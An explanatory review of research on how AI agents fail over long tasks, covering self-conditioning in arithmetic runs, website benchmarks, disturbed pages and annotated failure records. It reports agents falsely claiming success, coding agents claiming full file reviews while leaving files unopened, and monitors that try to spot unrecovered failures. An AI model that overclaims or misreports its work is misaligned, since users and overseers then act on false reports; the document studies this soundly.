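The models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them. Their accuracy fell slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up each number. The difficulty therefore lay in keeping track of one thing while doing another.

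### Do mistakes cause more mistakes?

Accuracy could fall in later turns because the context gets longer, or because of self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes when its context already contains mistakes it made. Ordinary runs can't separate these explanations, because later turns have both longer contexts and more past mistakes. Comparing error-filled runs with error-free ones can't separate them either, because the runs with errors may have had harder numbers to add.

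Sinha and colleagues therefore replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is right, a drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from the length of the context, since there are no past mistakes to cause it. Raising the share of wrong answers keeps the length the same, so any further drop must come from the errors.

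The smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with an error-free history, and their accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, so larger size largely removed the effect of length, at least up to 100 turns. But their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors.

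One possible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way. This helps them pick up the pattern when a prompt contains a few worked examples. A history full of wrong totals is also a set of examples, so the most likely continuation may be another wrong total.

The same two effects appear in longer written answers. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports an experiment that changed how much of a model's earlier text was correct. The model's later accuracy fell when the earlier text contained more errors. It also fell as the text got longer, even when the share of errors stayed fixed.

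### Thinking before each answer

"Thinking" models learn through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared, and accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this kind of training rewards correct results over likely continuations. The harness also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may have approached each turn afresh. Gemma3 models, which aren't thinking models, still did worse after a history of errors when prompted to reason step by step, although that test had to use reasoning written by a program.

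Thinking also let models do far more steps within a single turn. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers from the dictionary in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much stronger models have since replaced all four.

Thinking doesn't protect a model from every kind of past error. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models hard problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong solution cut gpt-oss-20b's success rate from 52% to 18%. GPT-5 lost less than one percentage point on those problems, but on 13 problems from the following year it fell from 88% to 82%, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 94% to 90%. Labelling the solution as wrong usually didn't remove the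 effect. In a number puzzle, the models' attempts were still closer in structure to the wrong solution than attempts they made without seeing it.

These results are compatible with the Qwen3 ones, because a wrong solution to the current problem is more directly misleading than a wrong total from 50 turns ago. Web agents can face both situations. An agent that retries a form with its failed attempt still in the context is closer to the experiment by Cheng and colleagues.

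Deleting a model's earlier reasoning can also reduce its accuracy. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, while the model had to make the calls in order and copy four large numbers from each call to the next. When the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning in the context, 21 of the 34 runs completed on one provider's servers gave exactly the right answer. When the harness removed the reasoning, the success rate fell sharply, with failures usually occurring within the first 12 to 24 calls. Putting the same text into the model's ordinary messages didn't help, so the cause may be the way this model learned to use its reasoning channel.

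A success rate of 62% over 196 calls implies that the model got about 99.75% of calls right. Another 71 runs with the same provider never produced an answer. Counting all of them as failures lowers the success rate to 20%, though some were development runs that Pai and Xian aborted. The experiment shows that a fairly small model can carry exact information through a long chain, but it doesn't establish how often the model will succeed.

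### Showing the model less of its past

If errors in the history cause more errors, hiding the history should help. Sinha and colleagues tested this on Gemma3 12B with a sliding window, which kept only the most recent turns in the context. The model did better with smaller windows. But the running-sum task suits this method unusually well, because the model needs only the last total and the next word. A web agent that can no longer see the user's budget, or the flights it has already ruled out, may not be able to continue.

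In another experiment, the models were told to check their previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before each new addition. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited. They often failed at the check itself, sometimes by making new arithmetic errors.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took the removal of history to its limit. Their system solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. Each call to the model covered one move and contained only the information needed for it. The system repeated the call until one answer had k more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent and there is only one competing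 wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the system picks a wrong move about once in a million moves, so it has a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle. A lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%.

Voting on each step works only if the model is usually right at every step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports that o4-mini was nearly perfect on most moves in the puzzle Checkers Jumping but wrong more than half the time on a few. Extra votes don't help on those moves, because most of them go to the wrong answer. On a version of the puzzle that takes 168 moves, voting on isolated moves succeeded in 16% of runs. The success rate rose to 56% when the model worked out several moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, which gave it a chance to notice that a move led to a dead end.

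The experiments also showed that self-conditioning can help. When GPT-5.2 got the first move of a sequence right, it became more accurate on the following ones. Removing all history therefore removes useful evidence along with the mistakes, and an agent that sees only the current state can't trace how an earlier error led to it.

### Does independence predict success on longer tasks?

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, in 23,392 runs. These tasks are more complicated than a running sum, but they are grouped into four lengths by how long a person would need. With a standard agent loop, the average success rate was 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on those of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on those of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on longer ones.

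They concluded that success falls faster than independent errors would predict. Qwen3 30B, one of their examples, succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks. If a task in the 30-minute to two-hour group is equivalent to four short ones, independent errors would give a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33.0%. The model achieved 22.2%. Self-conditioning could explain the gap, especially since the model ran with thinking turned off.

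However, eight of the ten models did better than independence predicts. GLM-4.5 Air, the only other model that did worse, fell about two points short of its prediction. On average, the ten models achieved 50.5%, compared with a prediction of 46%.

The factor of four is also questionable. A task that takes at least 30 minutes is at least six times as long as one that takes five minutes. With a factor of six, the prediction for Qwen3 30B drops to 19%, and all ten models score above their predictions. Human time may also be the wrong measure. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 tool calls, while programming tasks of similar length needed 15 to 25.

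That mismatch may also explain why average success stopped falling at the longest lengths. In programming, a score that gives credit for partly finished work fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

Khanal and colleagues report that the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it completed even the first part of the task rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. This suggests that the longer tasks were harder from the start, as in Zhao's arithmetic chains. Khanal and colleagues offer the rise as another sign that errors build on each other, but failures that early can't be the result of errors accumulating over the whole task.

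In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) varied the number of steps in 10,664 runs with nine models. Three kinds of task gave the model a series of instructions, such as updates to several account balances. In a fourth, the model had to follow a hidden chain of nodes, inspecting each one to find the next. Seven of the nine models solved every two-step chain, but none solved more than a third of the 16-step chains. The nine models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are all old or small by the standards of December 2026.

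Mittal concluded that success follows the compounding formula, which fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Some results on the hidden chain look quite different. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every run at four steps, in 87% at eight and in 13% at 16. With a constant error rate, 87% at eight steps would mean 76% at 16. Accuracy per step also fell within long runs, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. One wrong balance can make later balances wrong too, which could explain part of that drop. The turn accuracy that Sinha and colleagues used avoids this problem.

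The study's projections for longer tasks don't follow from the compounding formula. Mittal reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step and says the projections apply the formula to that figure. The table compares the projections with the formula's results.

| Steps | Stated projection | 0.61 raised to that power | Constant reliability needed for the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42% | 1.9% | 89.7% |
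| 15 | 36% | 0.06% | 93.4% |
| 30 | 30% | less than 0.001% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 24% | practically zero | 98.6% |

No single reliability value produces all four projections. Averaging a separate curve for each model might produce them, because a few nearly perfect models would keep the average high on long tasks while the rest failed. Mittal doesn't show the calculation, and such an average wouldn't describe any one agent, so the projections shouldn't serve as estimates of how often a web agent will succeed.

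Shortening the history had the opposite effect from the sliding window. With the full history, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36%. With a shortened history and a carried-over record of the current state, it cut them by about 50%. Mittal takes this as evidence that the number of steps matters more than the length of the context. But shortening the history also removed the model's earlier work, so the comparison doesn't isolate length. An agent's history can be shortened safely only if the agent can continue from what remains.

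Newer models still do worse on longer tasks, though the evidence comes from tasks that also require planning and knowledge. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), which simulates scientific investigations, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 8 of 14 eight-stage investigations, while a scripted solver solved 13. Of 32 failed runs on still longer investigations, 29 ended with space left in the notebook provided. In the other three, the notebook filled up only after the readings needed had dropped out of the context. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower when the 3D scenes they had to build involved more stages. GPT-6 Astra's score fell least when the model ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, so some of the decline depends on the software around the model.

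### When irrelevant text disrupts a counter

A single score for each step may not show which part of the step went wrong. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) separated the parts by giving Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a 400-step record-keeping task. In each message, the model received a short code, two numbers and a random token. It had to number the record, repeat the code in capitals, add the numbers and copy the token. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

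The record counter, which goes up by one at each record, was correct at all 8,000 steps across 20 runs. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs, and on one of the two machines used for the experiment, 63% of the lines had the wrong number. The inserted text had little visible effect on the additions and codes, whose error rate was 0.6% with it and 0.8% without it. The results from the other machine do not rule out a modest increase in errors.

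A list of the codes seen so far helped the model recognize duplicates, but the counter also failed in all 20 runs that included the list. Text that helps with one part of a task can therefore disrupt another, which matters for harnesses that add search results or saved notes before each step.

In a follow-up, Serval changed one number in the model's history, making the counter too high by ten. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. This differs from self-conditioning because the model still added one correctly each time, so it made no new mistakes under the turn accuracy measure used in the running-sum experiment. An early error can persist because each later step builds on the previous number.

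Repeating the correct number before every message returned the counter to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs. Over 200 steps with the irrelevant text, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without this reminder and in none with it. Neutral text of the same length didn't help. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight returned to the correct count for at least five steps, but four of those later went wrong again.

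The reminders came from a program that always had the correct number. A harness could supply similar reminders for facts it can check itself, such as how many pages the agent has opened, but usually not for facts the agent has to interpret, such as whether a fare includes a bag.

### How web tasks differ

In the running-sum and record-keeping tasks, the model gets no feedback when it makes an error. Websites often provide such feedback, for example by rejecting an impossible date or showing two tickets in the cart when the user wanted one. Experiments without it may therefore overstate how long errors last on the web.

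These experiments also leave out errors caused by changes in the world. Each word's number in the dictionary stays fixed throughout the run, whereas a fare can rise after the agent has noted it.

To look for self-conditioning in more realistic settings, Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated. From this reading, they roughly estimated that 33% of the failures in WebShop, a simulated online shop, resembled self-conditioning, for example when an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Nobody altered the history in those runs, so the agents may have repeated themselves because the task was hard rather than because of their earlier mistakes.

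All errors in the running sum also count the same. A wrong total at turn 12 does no more damage than one at turn 90, and the experimenters can restore the correct history at any point. On an airline's website, opening the wrong menu and buying the wrong ticket would each count as one error, but the agent can close the menu and may not be able to undo the purchase.

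## Website benchmarks: task length, disturbances and false reports of success

A website benchmark is a fixed set of web tasks with a rule for deciding whether an agent has completed each one. Unlike the running sum, benchmarks have pages that react to what the agent does and tasks that people want done. But they give researchers less control, because a failed task gets the same score whatever caused the failure.

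### Live websites and replicas

Researchers either test agents on live websites or build replicas that run on their own machines. Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) used live websites for *Odysseys*. They recruited 248 people in the US and UK to label tasks in their own Chrome histories, then joined related tasks into longer ones and added others, for a total of 200. In an easy task, the agent must find a Brussels sprouts recipe, the price page of a particular Dutch oven and a video about dishwasher installation. In one of the hardest, it must plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums.

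Testing on live sites exposes the agent to real adverts, odd layouts and slow pages, but the sites keep changing. *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* started from 543 existing tasks, found that many no longer worked, and kept 56 that an agent could still complete. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who trained a family of small web agents at Microsoft, had to update tasks with stale dates and rerun those that sites had blocked.

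The more serious gap is in testing state-changing actions. The Odysseys tasks mostly involve searching and comparing, because nobody wants a test agent to buy real tickets. A live benchmark therefore provides little evidence about the errors that are hardest to undo.

Benchmarks that use replicas of websites can include actions such as payments, because the replicas can be reset. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) imitates 17 services, including Gmail, Delta and Chase, and fills them with data for one invented user, Michael Scott from the sitcom *The Office*. The agent can send a colleague $100 from Michael's bank account, and the harness then restores the whole computer to its starting state. A replica can also give the grader better evidence. Awadallah and colleagues compare a replica's database before and after a run, which would reveal a booking that appears as confirmed on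 the screen but that the server never stored.

Replicas lose some of the web's disorder. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) lists features missing from its ten replicas, including content that updates live, pages that load in pieces and personalized recommendations. Awadallah and colleagues tested how much such differences matter by training an agent on replicas of four websites. It succeeded on 83% of tasks on the real sites, compared with 73% for an agent trained only on a little data from elsewhere. The replicas must resemble the originals in useful ways, though some of the gain may come from the extra training.

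Long tasks are harder to grade because one verdict has to cover many separate demands. Jang, Koh and colleagues split each task into about six requirements and had a language model judge each one. On 120 runs that people also checked, this method agreed with the people on whole tasks 93% of the time, compared with 75% for a model that gave a single verdict. The comparison somewhat favours judging by requirement, since the people had marked the same requirements. Both their benchmark and MYPCBENCH count a task as perfect only if the judge passes every requirement.

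### Success on longer tasks

By spring 2026, agents did well on short tasks but less well on longer ones. An agent that Awadallah and colleagues built on GPT-5.4 completed 83% of Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on popular live sites. On the longer Odysseys tasks, GPT-5.4 in a different harness achieved a perfect result 33.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model Jang, Koh and colleagues tested in April, did so 44.5% of the time. Both models are older than the strongest available in December 2026, so these scores show how success varied with task length that spring rather than how well agents do now.

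Opus 4.6 completed 97.8% of the easy tasks perfectly, 71.7% of the medium ones and 11.0% of the hard ones. The difficulty labels depend on how many stages a task's plan has and how many websites it involves. An easy task has at most five stages, each of which can take several clicks.

Opus 4.6 met 53% of the requirements on the hard tasks, but it met every requirement in only 11% of those tasks. If a task had six requirements, each with an independent 53% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all six would be about 2%. The higher actual rate suggests that successes cluster in some tasks and failures in others, so the average chance of meeting a requirement doesn't predict the chance of meeting all of them.

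The harness also caused part of the drop on hard tasks, because it stopped every run at 100 steps. Opus 4.6 reached that limit on 39% of tasks, and its partly successful runs lasted 97.4 steps on average, so many were still going when the harness stopped them. With a limit of 200 steps, Opus 4.6 completed far more tasks, but Qwen 3.5, a small open model, did not. The 100-step limit isn't unreasonable, since 100 steps took Opus 4.6 about half an hour and cost $2.50.

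The two leading models tended to fail in opposite ways. In six of its 12 runs that scored zero, Opus 4.6 kept collecting information until it reached the limit and never wrote the document the user wanted. In four of its seven zero-scoring runs, GPT-5.4 wrote a sensible plan but stopped after a few steps, sometimes without using the browser. Both models failed on tasks with many parallel parts, such as the stadium trip.

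Jang, Jang and colleagues measured task length by the number of applications involved. Opus 4.6 was perfect on 66% of tasks with one application and 36% (8 of 22) of those with seven or more. Each model attempted these 22 tasks only once, so Opus 4.6's underlying rate on them could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 57%. GPT-5.5 was perfect on one of the 22.

If an agent had an independent 66% chance of success in each application, it would complete a seven-application task about 5% of the time, so Opus 4.6 did much better than simple compounding predicts. The comparison is rough, because a task with one application may require more work in it. The recorded causes are also evidence against a slow build-up of errors. Of 884 failed requirements across six models, 354 failed because the agent declared the task finished too early, and 323 because it never opened an application it needed. An agent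 that reports success without having opened the restaurant app has lost track of part of the request, but it may have made no mistake in the apps it did open.

### Long runs as a result of error

Awadallah and colleagues plotted success against the number of steps in each run for their agents, which have 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Success fell as runs got longer at every size, and fell more steeply on the harder benchmarks. This does not show that length causes failure, because the number of steps depends on the agent as well as the task. The larger, more accurate models took fewer steps on average. A weaker agent takes more wrong turns, and each one adds steps.

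Suppose an agent attempts the same ten-step task 100 times. In 80 runs it makes no mistakes and completes the task in ten steps. In the other 20 it makes an early mistake and spends ten extra steps dealing with it. Half of these 20 runs succeed. The success rate is 100% for ten-step runs and 50% for twenty-step runs, although the task was always the same and every mistake came near the start.

Difficulty adds to the effect, because hard tasks usually need more steps and also contain harder ones. Step limits also add to it, because an agent that never finds the answer keeps going until the harness stops it, and its failure is counted in the longest group.

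Measuring task length before the agent starts avoids this problem. For each of their 1,800 tasks, Chung and colleagues computed the length of the shortest correct path through the site, which the agent's mistakes can't change. Agents were generally worse at finding the right item when this path was longer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 maintained their performance over longer paths than Qwen3.5, a large open model, did. This measure excludes detours, but tasks with longer paths may still be harder in other ways.

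*Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* keeps the task fixed and lengthens only the history. It divides each of its 56 tasks into two parts, the second of which depends on something from the first. For example, the agent might first look for hotels near an airport and then have to find restaurants near "that airport". It inserts records of unrelated tasks between the two parts until the history reaches a chosen length, from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens.

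The agents' success rate fell from 40–50% without the inserted records to below 10% in the worst cases with them, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the model. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4% to 2.7%, while that of o4-mini, which generates reasoning before its answer, fell from 46.2% to 21.2%. Both models date from 2025.

The history was irrelevant to the task, so this effect is separate from self-conditioning, in which a model's own past mistakes make it perform worse. Length isn't the only cause either, because the harness also moved the agent to the website of the last inserted task, and the agent had to work out where to go before it could begin. Across all the lengths tested, GPT-4.1 failed to get back to the right site in 72% of runs. Agents that got lost usually continued the last unrelated task, such as looking for restaurants on Yelp when the user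 wanted a theme park map. Having the models first summarize the relevant history modestly helped three of the four.

### Planning, finding and acting

Scores by task length don't show whether planning or execution failed. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) separated the two by giving the model a correct plan, much as the running-sum experiments did. They wrote short plans for 104 tasks on live websites, based on the essential stages that experts had marked for each task. Even with these plans, GPT-5-nano completed only 36.4% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%.

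Individual actions caused much of the trouble. About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of the web addresses it tried to open directly did not work. When the model wrote its own plans in PDDL, a formal language for specifying each stage's conditions and effects, it did only slightly worse than with the human plans. Better planning could therefore do little more to help these models, which are all small and read pages only as text.

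The model succeeded substantially more often when it could revise its plan once after trying it. The revised plans matched the human ones less closely, but the model could carry out more of their stages. Knowledge of the actual site seems to have mattered more than similarity to the human plans.

Chung and colleagues instead measured exploration and execution separately. Exploration is whether the agent had found the right item before its final action. They could check this because their replicas record each meaningful change, such as opening a product page or sending a reply. Execution is how often the agent then completed the task correctly, counting only runs in which it had found the right item.

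| Agent | Found the right item | Then acted correctly | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.3% | 78.6% | 34.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.4% | 92.4% | 82.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 93.7% | 85.3% |

All four agents failed more tasks while looking for the item than while acting on it. This is compatible with the finding that execution is the weak point, because the two groups define execution differently. If a plan says "find the cheapest bag with free delivery", Aghzal and colleagues count the searching and filtering as execution, while Chung and colleagues count them as exploration. Both sets of results place the main weakness in the work between having a plan and taking the final action.

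Some tasks contain decoys that look identical to the right item in a list and differ only in details shown on their own pages, such as the seller. When the number of decoys rose from one to three, the two strongest agents found the right item about 90% as often as before, while the other four found it 26% to 49% less often. Agents that acted too soon had most often skipped opening an item's page or moving to another part of the site, where they could have found the evidence in a click or two.

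### Disturbed pages

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when websites malfunction, which benchmarks usually leave out. They built ten replica websites with 149 tasks and ran each task on a clean site and under six kinds of disturbance. The tasks and instructions stayed the same, so any difference in results comes from the disturbance and the randomness of the runs. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as well as a group of computer science graduate students.

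The table gives averages over the eight models. The first figure is the share of checkpoints, such as reaching a page or filling in a form correctly, that the models passed, so it includes credit for unfinished tasks.

| Condition | Checkpoints passed | Steps, agents | Steps, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean site | 54% | 62 | 7.0 |
| Redundant or misleading page code | 50% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Rotated, shifted or resized elements | 46% | 64 | 7.0 |
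| 35% chance that an action fails | 46% | 67 | 10.3 |
| Pop-up windows | 43% | 73 | 9.7 |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31% | 87 | 7.8 |
| Some buttons need a double click, with no notice | 26% | 91 | 7.7 |

The step counts show the confound from the previous sections. The average run grew from 62 steps to as many as 91 when the disturbance caused more errors, even though the tasks didn't get longer. The harness stopped runs at 100 steps, so the increase could have been larger without that limit.

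Messy code and moved buttons caused limited trouble. The agents struggled far more when a familiar action stopped having its usual effect. In both double-click conditions, about 96% of runs contained the same action twice or more in a row, compared with 58% on the clean site. One agent repeated an action 92 times. The agents often didn't change their approach even though the failed clicks showed that something was wrong.

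Real websites rarely require an unexplained double click, and few fail on a third of all actions, so the numbers measure how well agents adapt under heavy stress and can't be read as failure rates for ordinary browsing. Still, the students passed every checkpoint in every condition, and the double-click rule added less than one step on average.

The notice about double clicks is also an instruction on a web page, and in this case agents were right to follow it. The notice raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 29% to 39%, but the average gain across the eight models was only about five percentage points.

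### False reports of success

Bai and colleagues also compared the successes the agents claimed with those they achieved. The agents claimed more successes than they achieved even on the clean sites. In the double-click conditions, real successes became rare while claims stayed fairly common. The ratio of claimed to real successes reached 5.3, which means that at least 81% of the claims in that case were false.

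Newer models also misreport their work, though the evidence comes from file review rather than web tasks. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as coding agents. The agents reviewed collections of files, such as a payments program or a set of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted in each model's context, and nothing in the instructions encouraged the agents to cut corners.

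In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even under a lenient test that counted a file as opened if the agent saw a single distinctive line from it. The agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything in 52.8% of these incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reported the gap in only 3 of its 59 incomplete runs, and Claude Fable 5 in 13 of 53.

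Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file, probably because they had read less. Their false claims hid the fact that their reviews were worse. Web agents may behave differently, but one that opens the pages of only 12 hotels and claims to have compared 20 could mislead its user in the same way.

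An agent can also finish more often without its answers getting better. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) describes agents that search many pages and combine what they find. After reinforcement learning, the best agent completed 96.0% of its runs, compared with 50.7% for the baseline model. The average F1 score, which falls when an answer omits required items or includes wrong ones, rose from 0.25 to 0.45. If unfinished runs scored zero, the average for finished runs was about 0.49 before and 0.47 after. On that assumption, nearly all the improvement came from answering questions that the baseline model left unanswered, though those questions may have been harder.

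The remaining failures included answers that lacked required fields, relied on outdated evidence or left out facts the agent had already found. A well-formed but incomplete answer is harder for the user to recognize as a failure than no answer at all.

Some agents hit the step limit more often than they falsely report success. In the long-history experiment, this was true of both Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which stopped too early in 16% of runs, and o4-mini, which did so in under 3%. But a false "done" ends the search for errors, so in Miranda's model of recovery it cuts the chance of getting back on track to zero. If the agent in the Delta flight search had declared success right after its misplaced click, it would not have seen a later page that could help it correct the mistake.

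If an agent falsely reports that it has booked a ticket, the traveller may not check the booking again until check-in. A run that hits its step limit also leaves the task unfinished, but the user knows to check. An agent that wrongly reports failure may lead the user to buy a second ticket.

Asking the same model whether it has finished may not help, because it will rely on the same record that led to the false report. Checking the website's own list of bookings would provide new evidence, and later trials test whether separate judges can catch such errors. Without a check, later steps rely on the false report. For example, a lead agent that receives "flight booked" from its web agent may reserve a non-refundable hotel for the same dates.

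## Annotated records of where runs go wrong and whether agents recover

A benchmark score doesn't show which step made a run fail, so researchers read and annotate the complete record of the run. They mark where an error starts, follow its effects to the wrong answer or stalled run that the user sees, and note whether the agent noticed the error and what it did about it. The agents made these errors on their own, whereas researchers planted the wrong totals in the running-sum experiments. But annotation takes judgement, and annotators can't prove from a record that the task would have succeeded without the error.

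### What counts as an error and as a recovery

Locating an error takes more than the agent's final message. For *CUADebug* (2026), six researchers annotated failed runs of computer-operating agents using a tool that displayed screenshots, click positions, action code and the agent's written reasoning. They had to base each decision on specific evidence, such as a mismatch between what the agent intended and what appeared on the screen, and write down what the agent should have done instead.

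Careful annotators can disagree about the step where a failure starts. Wang and colleagues look for the earliest departure from a correct state that leads to the failure. Most of their runs already had human labels for the "decisive" step, where a correction would have prevented the failure. In 52 of 88 runs, the two choices were at most one step apart. Wang and colleagues placed the start earlier in 37 runs, usually because a plan already contained the wrong assumption and the decisive step acted on it.

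*ReTerm* (2026), a study of agents that work in a command-line terminal, counts an error as recovered only if later evidence confirms that the correction worked, so an attempted fix or the agent's own claim of success isn't enough. Duan and colleagues similarly specify, for each error, an observable state that would show it is gone. The agent can reach that state by undoing its action or by finding another valid route. If the same mistake returns after a confirmed recovery, it counts as a new error.

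### How often agents correct their own errors

Duan and colleagues built the ReInBench dataset by annotating 1,259 runs, in which they found 1,403 errors. Most of the runs come from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop applications and browsers, where agents corrected 54.8% of their errors without outside help. The rest come from Online-Mind2Web, whose tasks all take place on websites, where the agent corrected 32.8%. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

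| Task set | Model | Runs | Errors | Corrected by the agent | Uncorrected errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop and browser | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Desktop and browser | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Desktop and browser | Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| Web only | GPT-5 | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

The two sets have no models in common, and their harnesses and records differ, so the lower rate in the web-only set doesn't show that websites make recovery harder. The OSWorld runs include screenshots, so an annotator can see that a field finally holds the right date. The web runs contain only the agent's text, feedback on its actions and descriptions of the elements it selected. If an agent fixed an error but the record doesn't show the fix, the error still counts as uncorrected.

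Comparisons within the OSWorld set are safer because the models attempted the same tasks. On tasks where all three models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 64.4% of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 43.8%. But a higher correction rate doesn't always mean fewer uncorrected errors. Kimi K2.5 corrected a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it made fewer, so it left slightly fewer uncorrected per run. This is also why the recovery formula (1 − εu)^T uses the product of the error rate and the share of errors left uncorrected.

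The median recovery took two steps in the OSWorld set and three in the web set, though the slowest took 78 and 48. Agents that recognized an error usually did so about one step after making it, but the time from recognition to correction varied much more. For 172 of the 725 corrected errors, the annotators found no point where the agent had recognized the problem. The medians exclude errors that the agents never corrected, so they don't show how long a supervisor should wait before stepping in.

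Among 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they corrected every error, 18.0% where they corrected some and 20.6% where they corrected none. One uncorrected error may be enough to make a task fail, as the recovery formula assumes. But the partly corrected runs probably include harder tasks, because a run needs at least two errors to be in that group and only one to be in the others. The formula is also too simple, since about a fifth of the runs with no corrections succeeded and two fifths of those with every error corrected failed.

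After an agent had corrected one error, it corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, but only 47.5% of errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that making the first correction helps the agent with the next. A simpler explanation is that the types of error an agent has already corrected are probably among the easier ones to correct, which would produce the same pattern without any learning.

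### Predicting which errors need help

If agents fix half their errors within a few steps, interrupting them at every error would waste effort. Duan and colleagues therefore built ReCoF, which predicts whether an agent will correct a given error. Its input is the user's goal and up to five recent steps, ending at the error. Several small classifiers, trained on past errors and their outcomes, each estimate the chance that the error will remain. A language model also predicts from the same input whether the error will remain, and a formula uses this yes-or-no prediction to set each classifier's weight.

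In a test on 238 errors from OSWorld tasks outside its training data, ReCoF identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agent never corrected, depending on the agent's model. About three in ten of its warnings were about errors the agent later fixed. Its main score, which weighs the two outcomes (corrected and uncorrected) equally, beat the best alternative by 11.3 percentage points for Kimi K2.5 and by 4.8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the gain was 1.3 points, less than the variation between repeated training runs.

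Duan and colleagues didn't run any interventions, so nobody knows whether acting on these predictions would help agents complete more tasks. The predictions also don't reflect how much damage an error could do while a supervisor waits.

ReCoF also has to be told which step contains the error, information a monitor in a real product wouldn't have. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the harder task of monitoring without that information, using agents that write and run code in a terminal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the first part of a run and judged whether it had already passed the point after which the agent never recovered. Its warnings were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the runs that had passed that point, or 28.8% when it also received the task's requirements. It flagged fewer than one in ten failures before that point. The monitor could recognize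 many failures only by comparing the agent's work with the user's request.

### Failed runs traced back to their start

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Of these, 29 came from Magentic-One, in which a lead agent directs a web surfer, a file reader and other helpers. In another 59, a manager assembled a team of named experts. The last seven came from a mixture of systems.

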